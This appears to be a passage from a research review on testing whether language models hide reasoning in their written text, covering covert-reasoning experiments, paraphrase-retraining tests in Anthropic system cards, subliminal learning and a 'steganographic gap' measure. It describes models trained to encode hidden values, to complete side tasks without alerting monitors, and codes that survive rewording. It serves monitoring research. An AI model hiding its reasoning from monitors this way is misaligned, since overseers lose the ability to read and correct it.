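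Resampling also changes much more than legibility. A model that happens to find an easy route may write clearly and answer correctly, even if the clear writing didn't help. Resampling can show whether legible attempts do as well as illegible ones, but testing whether a particular answer relied on a particular passage requires changing only that passage.

### Answering without the text

The no-reasoning baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when it answers immediately. If covert text doesn't raise accuracy above that level, there is no sign that the model uses the text to reason.

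A filler baseline, such as the 400 full stops in Karpov's test, also controls for the extra computation that writing makes possible. Karpov cites a 2024 study by Pfau and colleagues which showed that models can use meaningless tokens for this computation.

Karpov's comparison with filler covered only five of the study's 34 models. For each, Karpov searched for a difficulty level at which the model solved about 90% of problems with open reasoning and about 30% when answering immediately. The final test used only problems that the model had solved with open reasoning but failed when answering immediately.

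Each model then tried the same problems in two ways, covertly and with full stops. Covert reasoning counted as a success only if the answer was right and the monitor saw no open reasoning about the hidden problem. Karpov compared the two methods using McNemar's test, which ignores problems where both succeed or both fail. If the methods are equally good, each remaining problem is equally likely to favour either one.

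| Model | Only covert reasoning succeeded | Only full stops succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

The three Claude models clearly did worse when they had to reason covertly, but the differences for the two GPT models could be luck. Karpov also ran 36 tests on combinations of model and task, and only one favoured covert reasoning over answering immediately, by 9 problems to 2. Eleven coin tosses give nine or more heads about 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce about one such result in 36 tests.

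Models might have struggled because they had to remember a table for turning digits into letters. When Karpov removed the table, full stops still did better, by 53 problems to 14 across the five models.

The comparison somewhat favours the full stops, because they only had to lead to the right answer, while the covert text also had to get past a monitor. Some models reasoned openly despite being told to hide their reasoning, which counted as a failure. The test is therefore good evidence that these models couldn't reason covertly when prompted, but it doesn't show that everything they wrote was useless to them.

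Opus also did surprisingly well when it wrote full stops before answering. It solved at least 128 of about 150 problems, all of which it had failed when answering immediately. Either the full stops helped a great deal or some of the replies contained other text, so an investigator using this baseline should check what the model wrote.

### Accuracy at each step

Schulz and colleagues looked more closely at where covert reasoning breaks down. They gave models an ordinary question and a second, hidden task with many small steps. In one version, the model tracked a value of 0 or 1, and each step either kept the value or flipped it. The model had to record the value after every step in its answer to the ordinary question, for example by bolding a word for 1 and leaving it plain for 0. It then gave the final value on a separate line, which the researchers removed before showing the answer to the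 monitor. They switched off the model's chain of thought, so it had nowhere else to write the intermediate values.

A program decoded the recorded values and scored each position separately. When the researchers supplied the values and a model only had to hide them, accuracy was near 100% at every position. When the model had to both calculate and hide the values, it got the first few right, but the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed the first few values internally and wrote them down, but never read them back to work out the next one.

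A single overall score can hide this pattern. They used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a five-step version. The model learned to hide given values within about a hundred training steps, and to reason in an undisguised code even faster. Covert reasoning stalled at 69% accuracy after 760 training steps, about the same as the 70% expected on average from getting two values right and guessing the other three. The model got the first value right and was close to guessing from the third onward.

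They also used a harder hidden task, a shell game in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball internally through arbitrarily many moves, so long sequences require written steps. With codes that work in any text, no prompted model did better with covert reasoning than with no reasoning. GPT-5.5 beat its no-reasoning baseline when it could write the code openly.

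Fine-tuning on correctly encoded examples sometimes taught models to hide information in their text. Qwen needed 500 training steps to learn to hide given values in bold and other formatting, and 10,200 to learn to compute running totals covertly in the same way. The other models that learned covert reasoning needed at least 2.4 times as many steps for it as for hiding given values. Several did not learn it within the limits the researchers set.

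Qwen's progress was also abrupt. It got no complete sequences right in the first 4,300 steps, and its accuracy was still below 10% at around step 9,500. About 900 steps later, it was above 90%. A model that fails this kind of test at one point in training could therefore pass it soon afterwards.

### One task where covert reasoning worked

The exception was a packing problem, in which the model has to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Its instructions are to try 24 random combinations and keep the best, so each combination can record a 0 or a 1 depending on whether it includes item A.

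Of nine prompted models, only GPT-5.5 succeeded. It recorded all 24 values correctly and got the final one right 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it scored 46%, no better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning worked here too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100% on a nine-step version within about 20 training steps when every hidden value earned a reward. When only the final answer earned one, it stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. The larger model's hidden values also became correct, although they earned no reward. The prompt described the code, so the model did not invent it. The monitor gave its answers an average suspicion score of 5.2 out of 10.

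Schulz and colleagues suggest that the task is easy because the combinations are arbitrary, so the model can choose them to suit the code without making its answer worse. They recommend watching for similar choices in the work of AI agents, such as variable names.

GPT-5.5's gain of 46 percentage points is the strongest sign of covert reasoning in a prompted model, but the experiment lacks a useful control. The model answered immediately in the baseline, but wrote out 24 combinations first in the covert version. Having it write the same combinations without encoding anything would show how much of the gain came from the extra space to write before answering. The other eight models had the same space and lost track, so the space alone was evidently not enough for them.

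### Corrupting one value

A more direct test is to change one recorded value and see whether the error carries forward. Suppose the hidden task is to keep a running total that returns to 0 after 2. The true total is 2 and the next two steps each add 1, so the following totals should be 0 and 1. The investigator changes the recorded 2 to a 0 and lets the model continue. The model will write 1 and 2 if it relies on the record, or 0 and 1 if it recalculates the total internally.

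Schulz and colleagues ran this test on the models they had trained successfully, but not on GPT-5.5. They corrupted each of nine positions 20 times, for 180 continuations per model. The two models trained by reinforcement learning on the packing problem carried the error into 84% and 71% of later values, so they were evidently reading their own hidden record.

In the Qwen model that had learned running totals by fine-tuning, the effect of an error depended on its position. When the researchers corrupted the first value, only 2.5% of later values followed the error. This rose to 8%, 19% and 45% for the second, third and fourth positions, and to between 80% and 95% for later ones. Apparently the model could redo about three or four steps internally and had to rely on the written totals beyond that. The unsuccessful models also began to guess at roughly this point.

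An investigator who corrupted only early values would therefore have concluded that Qwen did not use its hidden record. Corrupting late values is a better test, because the model is less likely to be able to recompute them.

Two models trained in the same way can use a record differently. On the running totals, 53% of later values from the model Inkling-Small followed the error and 24% returned to the truth. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, 28% followed the error and 43% returned to the truth. The remaining values matched neither, perhaps because the edit disrupted the model's calculations. The test also creates a conflict that wouldn't normally arise, so it shows which one the model follows when the record and its internal calculation disagree. A model might normally use its record but still override an obvious mistake.

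In a swap test, the investigator puts the whole hidden record under a different question, so there is no need to single out one value. The model then gives only the final answer. If that answer fits the original question, it came from the record. Schulz and colleagues describe this test but report results only for corrupted values.

### An improvement that did not come from the code

Covert text can also raise accuracy without carrying a message. Zolkowski and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 scored 75.6% on a hidden task when it had to encode its steps in the first letters of its sentences, compared with 72.1% without a code. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability.

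The encoding instructions also explained the hidden task in more detail than the baseline prompt did. Adding that explanation to the baseline, without asking the models to encode anything, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. A second code, based on the number of words in each sentence, gave no model an advantage over this fairer baseline.

The first-letter code still helped two of them. In follow-up runs of about 4,000 answers each, GPT-5-nano gained 3.7 points and Qwen3-235B gained 5.3. But the first letters matched the hidden steps no more often than they would by chance, and answers that encoded the steps better were no more likely to be correct.

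Writing more text before answering didn't explain the gain either. On the longest sequences, Qwen scored 58.3% with the encoding instruction, 49.9% on the fairer baseline, and 48.6% when it first wrote an ordinary answer with nothing encoded in it. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the instruction to encode one step per sentence made the models work through the task one step at a time without writing the steps down, but they have not tested this.

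Decoding the text showed that it didn't contain the intended code. Final accuracy alone would have suggested a hidden channel, so a test of behaviour works best together with a test of content.

### A new baseline for each model

All these tests are less informative when a model can do the task internally. Rewording the text, deleting it or corrupting a value in it may then leave the model's answer unchanged, even if the text contains a complete hidden record, and covert text can do little to raise the model's accuracy.

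This is a growing problem, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

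One of AISI's tests measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without written steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A 20-minute problem would have been a reasonable test of hidden reasoning in the earlier models, but GPT-6 Astra may not need to write anything to solve it.

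An investigator also cannot assume that similar models have similar baselines. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to a model's architecture. Baselines can differ widely even among one company's models. In Karpov's calibration, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 37% of arithmetic problems with five numbers of up to two digits when it answered immediately, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 24% of problems with ten numbers of up to three digits.

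If a model does too well without writing anything, the investigator can make the task longer. When the keep-or-flip task had ten steps, GPT-5.5 got 45 of 50 final values right this way, which left little room for a hidden record to improve its score. At 24 steps it could only guess, so Schulz and colleagues could see whether the hidden record helped.

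## Retraining models on reworded text

A model that continues from reworded notes may do worse simply because the notes no longer look like its own. Even a small change of format can have this effect. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) asked a model to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks, and its accuracy on maths problems fell by 7% without any rewording. If the text is reworded after every paragraph, the model may also start to imitate the paraphraser's style. The paraphraser then rewords the imitation, and the text can get worse with each round.

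Retraining avoids both problems. The investigator starts with the base model, a version that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning, and trains one copy to imitate the reasoning model's original chains of thought and another to imitate reworded versions. Researchers call this distillation and the copies students. Each student then solves new problems from beginning to end in the style it has learned, without a paraphraser.

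Suppose the reasoning model records a bit by choosing a bulleted or a numbered list, then uses that bit later to pick its next step. A paraphraser that turns every list into bullets erases the bit. In the reworded text, the next step still varies, but the list no longer helps predict it. A student trained on this text can't learn to use the list this way, so it should score lower than one trained on the original text.

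### Ten thousand maths solutions

Roger, who also worked on the 2023 rewording experiment with Greenblatt, collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a maths problem correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them, under instructions to use a common, standardised format so that the student wouldn't struggle with an unusual style. Roger dropped about one in ten pairs of texts because rewording had changed the length by 25%.

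One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model then learned to write the original reasoning followed by the final answer, and a second copy learned to do the same with the reworded reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their scores differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, based on 1,500 answers each. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but their scores also depended little on which text they had learned from.

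The reasoning was necessary. Two other student models did poorly, one trained on empty chains of thought and the other trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Roger estimates that reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

The rewording sometimes changed the meaning. In one example, the original model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then stopped to double-check. The paraphraser replaced this hesitation with "This is wrong." The model trained on the reworded text learned this phrase, and on the same problem it rejected a correct value for the cosine. Some of the 1.4-point gap may therefore come from such paraphrasing errors.

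Roger also had the paraphraser reword each text in separate chunks, with slightly different instructions, which made the style less consistent. Students trained on this version did slightly worse. Roger thinks the difference is probably real because it appeared with several base models. Rewording in chunks might break more of a code, but an inconsistent style may also be harder to learn, and Roger had not filtered out the chunked texts whose length had changed a lot.

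Roger also tried a cruder way to break a code, deleting words at random, with one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered the model's score slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the original texts had contained a fragile code, deletions should have lowered the score more for them than for the reworded texts, where rewording would already have damaged the code. Roger found no significant difference between the two, but considers the experiment ambiguous because base models have trouble imitating any badly damaged text.

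### From a gap to a bound

A small gap is reassuring only if the paraphraser destroyed a good part of any code. In the discussion under Roger's essay, a commenter pointed out that the paraphraser might only have translated the code. If it turns every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into numbers, the bit is still there, and a student can learn the new version. Roger replied that the paraphraser had made many patterns uniform and varied others at random, and that it would be very surprising if this had broken less than 20% of the link between the wording and the answer.

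That estimate puts an upper bound on E, the number of accuracy points the model gains from codes in its wording. Let b be the share of that gain that rewording destroys. The student trained on the reworded text then loses b × E points, so E is the gap divided by b. With a gap of 1.4 points and b of at least 0.2, E is at most 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points.

Roger doesn't find this very frightening compared with a total benefit of more than 50 points, but would be very concerned if a future model showed a gap of about 5 points. The same calculation would then give an upper bound of 25 points, half of a 50-point benefit.

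The measured gap is uncertain. If a model answers 80% of the problems correctly (an assumed figure), the standard error of its score over 1,500 answers is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,500), or about 1.03 percentage points. If the two students' answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that, or about 1.46 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap would then be 1.4 + 1.96 × 1.46, or about 4.3 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives a bound of about 21 points.

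The table shows how much the bound depends on the share of the link that rewording breaks.

| Share of the link broken | Bound from the measured gap | Bound from the top of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 20% | 7 points | 21 points |
| 10% | 14 points | 43 points |

The right-hand column is somewhat pessimistic because both students answered the same problems, which makes the comparison between them more precise. But it also leaves out chance differences between training runs. More test answers would reduce the sampling error only slowly. Reducing the standard error of the gap to half a point would take about 12,800 answers per student.

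The 20% figure is harder to determine precisely because it is based on Roger's reading of the paraphrases. An investigator could plant codes in maths solutions and measure the share directly.

The bound also assumes that breaking 20% of a code removes 20% of its benefit. But a model could record each value twice, once in the type of list and once in the wording of a heading. A paraphraser that removed every list would then break half of the record, but the student would still get just as many answers right, and the gap would be zero.

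Roger adds that if a small amount of visible reasoning provides most of the 50-point benefit, comparing 7 points with 50 understates how much of the reasoning could be hidden.

### Codes that the test would miss

Anwar and colleagues argue that both a gap and the absence of one are hard to interpret. A gap could appear without any code if the paraphraser drops a legitimate step or produces text that is harder to learn from for some unrelated reason. Researchers have also built codes that survive rewording, and these would leave no gap.

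A student may also fail to learn a code from its training examples. Both students would then lack the code, and they could score the same even if the original model depended on it. This is a realistic risk because models learned covert reasoning slowly in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues. Ten thousand maths solutions may be too few to teach a student a complicated code without an explanation.

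Comparing the student of the original text with the reasoning model itself is a partial check for this. If the student does nearly as well, it has either learned the code or can do without it. If it does much worse, equal scores between the two students are weak evidence of what the reasoning model relied on. A better check would be a positive control, in which the investigator trains a model that definitely reasons in a known code, runs the whole test on it, and sees whether a gap appears between the students. Anwar and colleagues propose a different measure, which compares a reader who knows the code with one who doesn't.

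Roger had already acknowledged several of these problems. One is that a code might help a model discover good solutions during reinforcement learning, and those solutions might still work when written out in plain words. A student model trained on the reworded text would then gain the benefit without the code. Even so, Roger thinks high scores would be surprising, because the code would have to be useful during learning but unnecessary afterwards.

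Another commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too closely related to the model under test, and might recognise that model's code and preserve it. Roger thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying. It was hard to find one that would reword long texts, since the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly would not.

Commenters also questioned the choice of maths. There is little pressure on a model to compress its reasoning into a code if nothing penalises long outputs, and the solutions in this experiment came from a model with a fairly high length limit. Roger agreed that solutions written under a tighter limit would be interesting. But maths is where reasoning helps most, and companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on it, so Roger considers it one of the more likely places for a code to appear. Roger thinks the results mostly rule out the possibility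 that English is so inefficient that even mild pressure on length produces a lot of hidden reasoning.

The test can't detect reasoning that misleads through its meaning. A commenter described a model that avoids making an objectionable statement and instead reaches the same result by citing a defensible reason, such as being helpful. Rewording leaves this argument intact. Roger worries about this more than about codes in the syntax, but guesses that current models do equally little of both.

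### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since used the test on its own models before release. An earlier Anthropic card has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the procedure. Anthropic took 11,000 maths transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, had Claude Sonnet 4 reword the reasoning, and trained two copies of the Opus 4.6 base model. The two copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, an American school competition with 30 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

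According to Anthropic, the paraphraser repeats large chunks of the original text less often than Roger's did, so Roger's may have left much of any hidden code intact.

However, 16 attempts at 30 problems make only 480 answers per student. If the students were right 80% of the time and every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points. Even if the two had scored the same, by Roger's calculation, there could still be up to about 25 points of hidden reasoning. This is only a rough guide because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent.

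Anthropic concludes that whatever the paraphraser failed to preserve made no meaningful difference to performance, and that people can therefore probably understand most of the information the model uses on maths. This inference assumes that people can understand everything the paraphraser preserves, which would be false if the text contained a code that survives rewording.

Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training. Anthropic expects the results to hold for the released model, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and a code would probably emerge gradually. That may be right, but Schulz and colleagues' Qwen model learned covert reasoning late and abruptly. That model had worked examples of the code to learn from, though, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

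In April 2026, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reported the same test with 9,000 transcripts and an internal maths benchmark, and the scores were again very similar. The paraphraser was still Claude Sonnet 4, by then much weaker than the model whose text it was rewording, and a weak paraphraser may not change text it doesn't understand well enough to reword. Anthropic adds that even if Mythos Preview does not encode its reasoning, it may still omit things that a monitor would need to see.

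This caveat matters because a model can keep a plan out of its reasoning without encoding it, and retraining on reworded maths solutions would not reveal the omission. The Opus 4.6 card also reports results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time.

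Anthropic seems to have moved on to other tests. Its 2026 cards for Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September) have no section on encoded content. The Mythos 5 card instead has a section on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and the Mythos 5.1 card has one on how well the model can control what its reasoning shows.

This is unfortunate because the models' reasoning has become harder to read. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and more jargon-heavy than that of earlier models. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The reassuring results from early 2026 come from models whose text was still consistently easy to follow.

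### Preferences that pass through faithful paraphrases

Distillation can also transmit things unrelated to a text's subject, as in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the effect in 2025, trained students on number sequences from a teacher that favoured owls. The students then chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

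*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used paraphrases instead of number sequences, which have no meaning to check against an original. Paraphrasing fixed the meaning, so the teacher could choose only the wording. The 1,000 source sentences were about subjects other than animals, such as microscopes. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, prompted to love a particular animal. A second teacher reworded the same sentences without that prompt.

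A judge model scored how faithful each paraphrase was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded anything at 0.95 or below. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. A second judge then rejected only about 2% of what was left. The researchers trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from one teacher or the other, then asked them 50 questions about their favourite animal, each question 200 times.

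In another version, the source sentences insulted the animal. For example, a teacher that loved dolphins had to reword the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, and the filters checked that it had not softened the claim. The table shows how much more often students named the animal when their teacher loved it than when their teacher was neutral.

| Animal | Sentences about other things | Sentences insulting the animal |
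|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The insults made almost no difference. They also didn't produce the preference by themselves, since students trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model before any training. The dolphin and eagle results are strong, but the wolf result is weaker because its p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals.

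Filtering may not have removed every trace of meaning. The teacher's prompt told it to fill its answers with love for the animal. When the researchers read the paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, they found that the teacher had softened or reversed seven insults about dolphins and two about eagles. But they did not have people check whether the paraphrases in general were faithful to the originals. They also looked for suspicious words and found little. "Wave", for example, appeared five times in the dolphin lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, always where the context called for it. They still say that they can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning. Their error bars measure variation between questions, not how much the results would change with another training run.

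### How unrelated text can carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction, such as towards talking about cats, when added to its activations. They argue that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns the vector from the teacher's text.

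They found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the prompt about cats and with a neutral prompt. They found the student's vector by averaging the change in its activations from training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. For a student of a neutral teacher, the similarity was only about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

They then intervened on both the teacher and the student, mostly using number sequences and two small open models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its text passed on almost none of the preference, even though the prompt was still there. When they added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, its text passed on the preference. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model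 also produced the preference.

The vector affects everything the teacher writes, including which numbers it picks. Many of these effects are specific to one model and have nothing to do with cats. A student with the same internals can imitate the teacher's choices by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also represents cats in that model. In a different model, the same concept has a different direction, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models. To check this, the researchers steered one model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted another model's text. Steering the open model OLMo this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

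This account also helps predict which traits pass. Across the 16 animals tested, preferences passed to students more readily if the vector could also change the model's preference directly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and students did not acquire those preferences. Students even learned random vectors, which have no meaning, so training can change a model internally without producing a trait anyone would notice.

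The effect depends on how the student trains. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), which some researchers consider responsible for the whole phenomenon. Subliminal learning also required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the update size separately for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, very large updates to a few parameters outweighed the small, consistent updates in the steering vector's direction. Blank and colleagues say the steering-vector explanation also holds for paraphrases, though most of their evidence comes from experiments with numbers.

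### What clean text can still do

These experiments show that wording can change a model's behaviour even when readers and filters find nothing wrong with it. The change may involve very little information, since singling out one of five animals takes only about 2.3 bits. The student had 10,000 paraphrases to learn from, and training can add up a slight tendency across all of them even though a filter that examines one at a time has almost nothing to detect.

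However, the students changed because training altered their weights. Neither study tested whether a model behaves differently after reading such text in its prompt or in its own chain of thought. Subliminal learning is therefore strong evidence against relying on filters to clean training data, but much weaker evidence that models reason in hidden codes.

Retraining tests can also miss hidden traits, because two students can score the same on maths and still differ in a preference the test didn't measure. A paraphraser that removes one model's patterns may also introduce its own, as the teacher that loved dolphins did. Using a paraphraser from a different model family should reduce this risk, since traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote any training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

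## Comparing a reader who knows the code with one who does not

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers of the same text, rather than two versions of the text as retraining on reworded text does. If a text hides a message that matters for some task, it should help the receiver, who knows the code, more than it helps an outside reader of similar ability who doesn't. They measure the hidden message by the size of that difference. The investigator doesn't have to decode the message or collect texts known to be clean.

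### Usable information

The proposal builds on a measure of information that accounts for the reader's abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The mutual information between the messages and the opponent's plans is high because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but the messages are nearly useless to anyone else.

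Their alternative, usable information, is the amount by which a text improves a particular kind of reader's predictions. The reader gives a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the right one. A reader who was certain of the right answer loses 0 bits, and one who gave it a probability of 50% loses 1 bit. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and H_V the lowest average loss that any of them achieves. The usable information in a text X about an unknown Y is then

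I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose a long encrypted report reveals whether an attack will come by land or by sea, and both are equally likely. Before seeing the report, every reader's average prediction loss is 1 bit. The report doesn't help a reader without the key predict better than chance, so it gives that reader 0 bits of usable information. A reader with the key becomes certain and gets 1 bit. If the cipher is one that unlimited computing power could break, such as RSA, the mutual information is 1 bit regardless of the reader.

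If someone decrypts the report and passes on the plain text, the usable information for the reader without the key rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information can't rise this way, because processing a text never adds mutual information about anything outside it. The two measures agree only when V contains every possible prediction method.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues replace the loss in bits with any score the investigator chooses, usually the share of correct answers. They do this because probabilities from different language models partly reflect differences in style, which makes them hard to compare.

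Let U be the best average score a reader can achieve on the chosen task. Each reader's gain is its score with the text minus its score without it:

I_rec = U_rec(task and text) − U_rec(task)

I_sen = U_sen(task and text) − U_sen(task)

The "sen" is for Sentinel, the outside reader. The steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

(I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

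This is the share of the receiver's gain that the outside reader misses. It is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

One experiment compared three versions of the small model trained on coin flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second used the "Sun" and "Moon" code, and the third used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. When the third model read its own text, its gain was 0.52, about as large as possible on a task where guessing is right half the time. The second model, which knew only two of the four codewords, gained 0.37 from the same text. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29.

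If all four codewords were equally common, a reader who understood "Sun" and "Moon" and guessed at the other two would gain only about 0.25. The second model evidently decoded some of the unfamiliar words, perhaps from the flips around them.

### Running the comparison

In a test of hidden reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an audit task with known answers, on which the suspected message would help. It can be the problem the model was solving or something else, such as finding the input that triggers a flaw in a program.
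2. Have the model write several texts for each problem. Anwar and colleagues usually collected five.
3. Give both readers the task without the text and tell them to answer immediately.
4. Give both readers the task and the text, and tell them to answer immediately from the text.
5. Subtract each reader's score without the text from its score with it. If the text lowered a reader's score, count the gain as zero, because the reader could have ignored it.
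6. Subtract the outside reader's gain from the receiver's.

Readers have to answer immediately because, with time to reason, they could solve the problem themselves, and the text would seem to add nothing. But this rule also gives the outside reader no time to work out a code. With the Sun and Moon code, the gap shrank when the outside reader could reason for longer. A large gap under this rule therefore shows only that the outside reader couldn't use the text immediately.

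### Ciphers and codebooks

In their simplest experiment, Anwar and colleagues created the difference between the readers artificially. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on three sets of problems. The receiver read this text unchanged, while the outside reader, another copy of the same model, got a version with some words in ROT-13. The researchers spelled out the numbers first, because ROT-13 doesn't change digits.

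The normalised gap was about 0 when no words were enciphered and 1 when every word was. When half of the words were enciphered, it was 0.20 for coin flips, 0.41 for school maths problems and 0.55 for harder multiple-choice questions. So the measure responds to partial encoding, but the same amount of cipher can produce very different gaps on different tasks. The experiment is a rather weak test of the idea because the two readers did not get the same text.

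The codebook experiment avoids this problem. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the third coin-flip model was the receiver and the plain-words model was the outside reader, and 0.70 when the plain-words model read the second model's text. The outside reader lacked two codewords in the 0.70 pairing, as it did in the pairing that scored 0.29. The number of unknown codewords is therefore a poor predictor of how much a reader will miss, so the investigator has to measure it.

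The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that hid a secret input in a letter-pair cipher is a harder case because the model produced the cipher itself. After 5,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.65 with GPT-5 as the outside reader and 0.10 with the original GPT-4.1. After 6,000 examples, the gap with GPT-5 reached the maximum of 1.00.

That last figure is misleading, and not only because of GPT-5's empty replies. The receiver's gain had fallen from 87 percentage points to 24, so there was much less for GPT-5 to miss, and the gap in percentage points fell from 56 to 24. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the gap in percentage points shrank for all four outside readers, although Anwar and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the gap grows with cipher training. An investigator should report the receiver's gain alongside the normalised gap, because the normalised gap can be 1 even when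 a message barely helps the receiver.

### Two questions about the same text

The gap also depends on the audit task. Anwar and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" to the beginning of about half of their solutions to school maths problems. They then encoded the outside reader's copy in ROT-13 but left the digits unchanged.

When asked for the answer to the maths problem, the receiver gained 58.4 percentage points and the outside reader 57.7, because the digits were enough to answer it. When asked whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the receiver gained 45 points and the outside reader less than half a point. The first task alone would have shown almost no gap between the two readers, even though the outside reader could not read the words in the text.

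Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of audit tasks based on specific dangers. This is sensible, but the investigator needs some idea of what a model might be hiding. A decoder trained on labelled secrets has a similar limitation.

### A paraphraser trained to close the gap

Rewording a text can close the gap between the two readers either by destroying the hidden message or by translating it into plain language. Most paraphrasers in earlier experiments were meant to destroy the message, but Anwar and colleagues trained one to translate it.

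Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning to paraphrase the coin-flip texts with four codewords. The reward was higher when the paraphrase helped the two readers equally. The model lost reward if the receiver answered incorrectly from the paraphrase after answering correctly from the original text. Without that penalty, the model could have closed the gap between the readers by deleting everything useful.

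| Text given to the readers | Receiver's gain | Outside reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 points | 4 points | 0.93 |
| Reworded, trained only to preserve the receiver's answer | 51 points | 5 points | 0.91 |
| Reworded, trained to close the gap as well | 51 points | 48 points | 0.06 |

In principle, a paraphraser could earn this reward by solving the problem and writing the answer into the text. In the published samples, the one trained on this reward instead translated each codeword into "Heads" or "Tails", in the right order. The paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer mostly copied the text, including the codewords.

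So researchers can use the gap to train a decoder even if nobody has labelled the codewords. But the training required the correct final answers and access to both readers, and this code had only four words. The experiment doesn't show whether such a paraphraser could translate a code it hadn't seen in training.

### A code that anyone can read

Some codes are visible to every reader. Anwar and colleagues tested this with another version of the loan task, in which Qwen2.5-7B learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitating planted examples. The lender rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one. The model had to summarise each application and then predict the decision from its own summary. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality.

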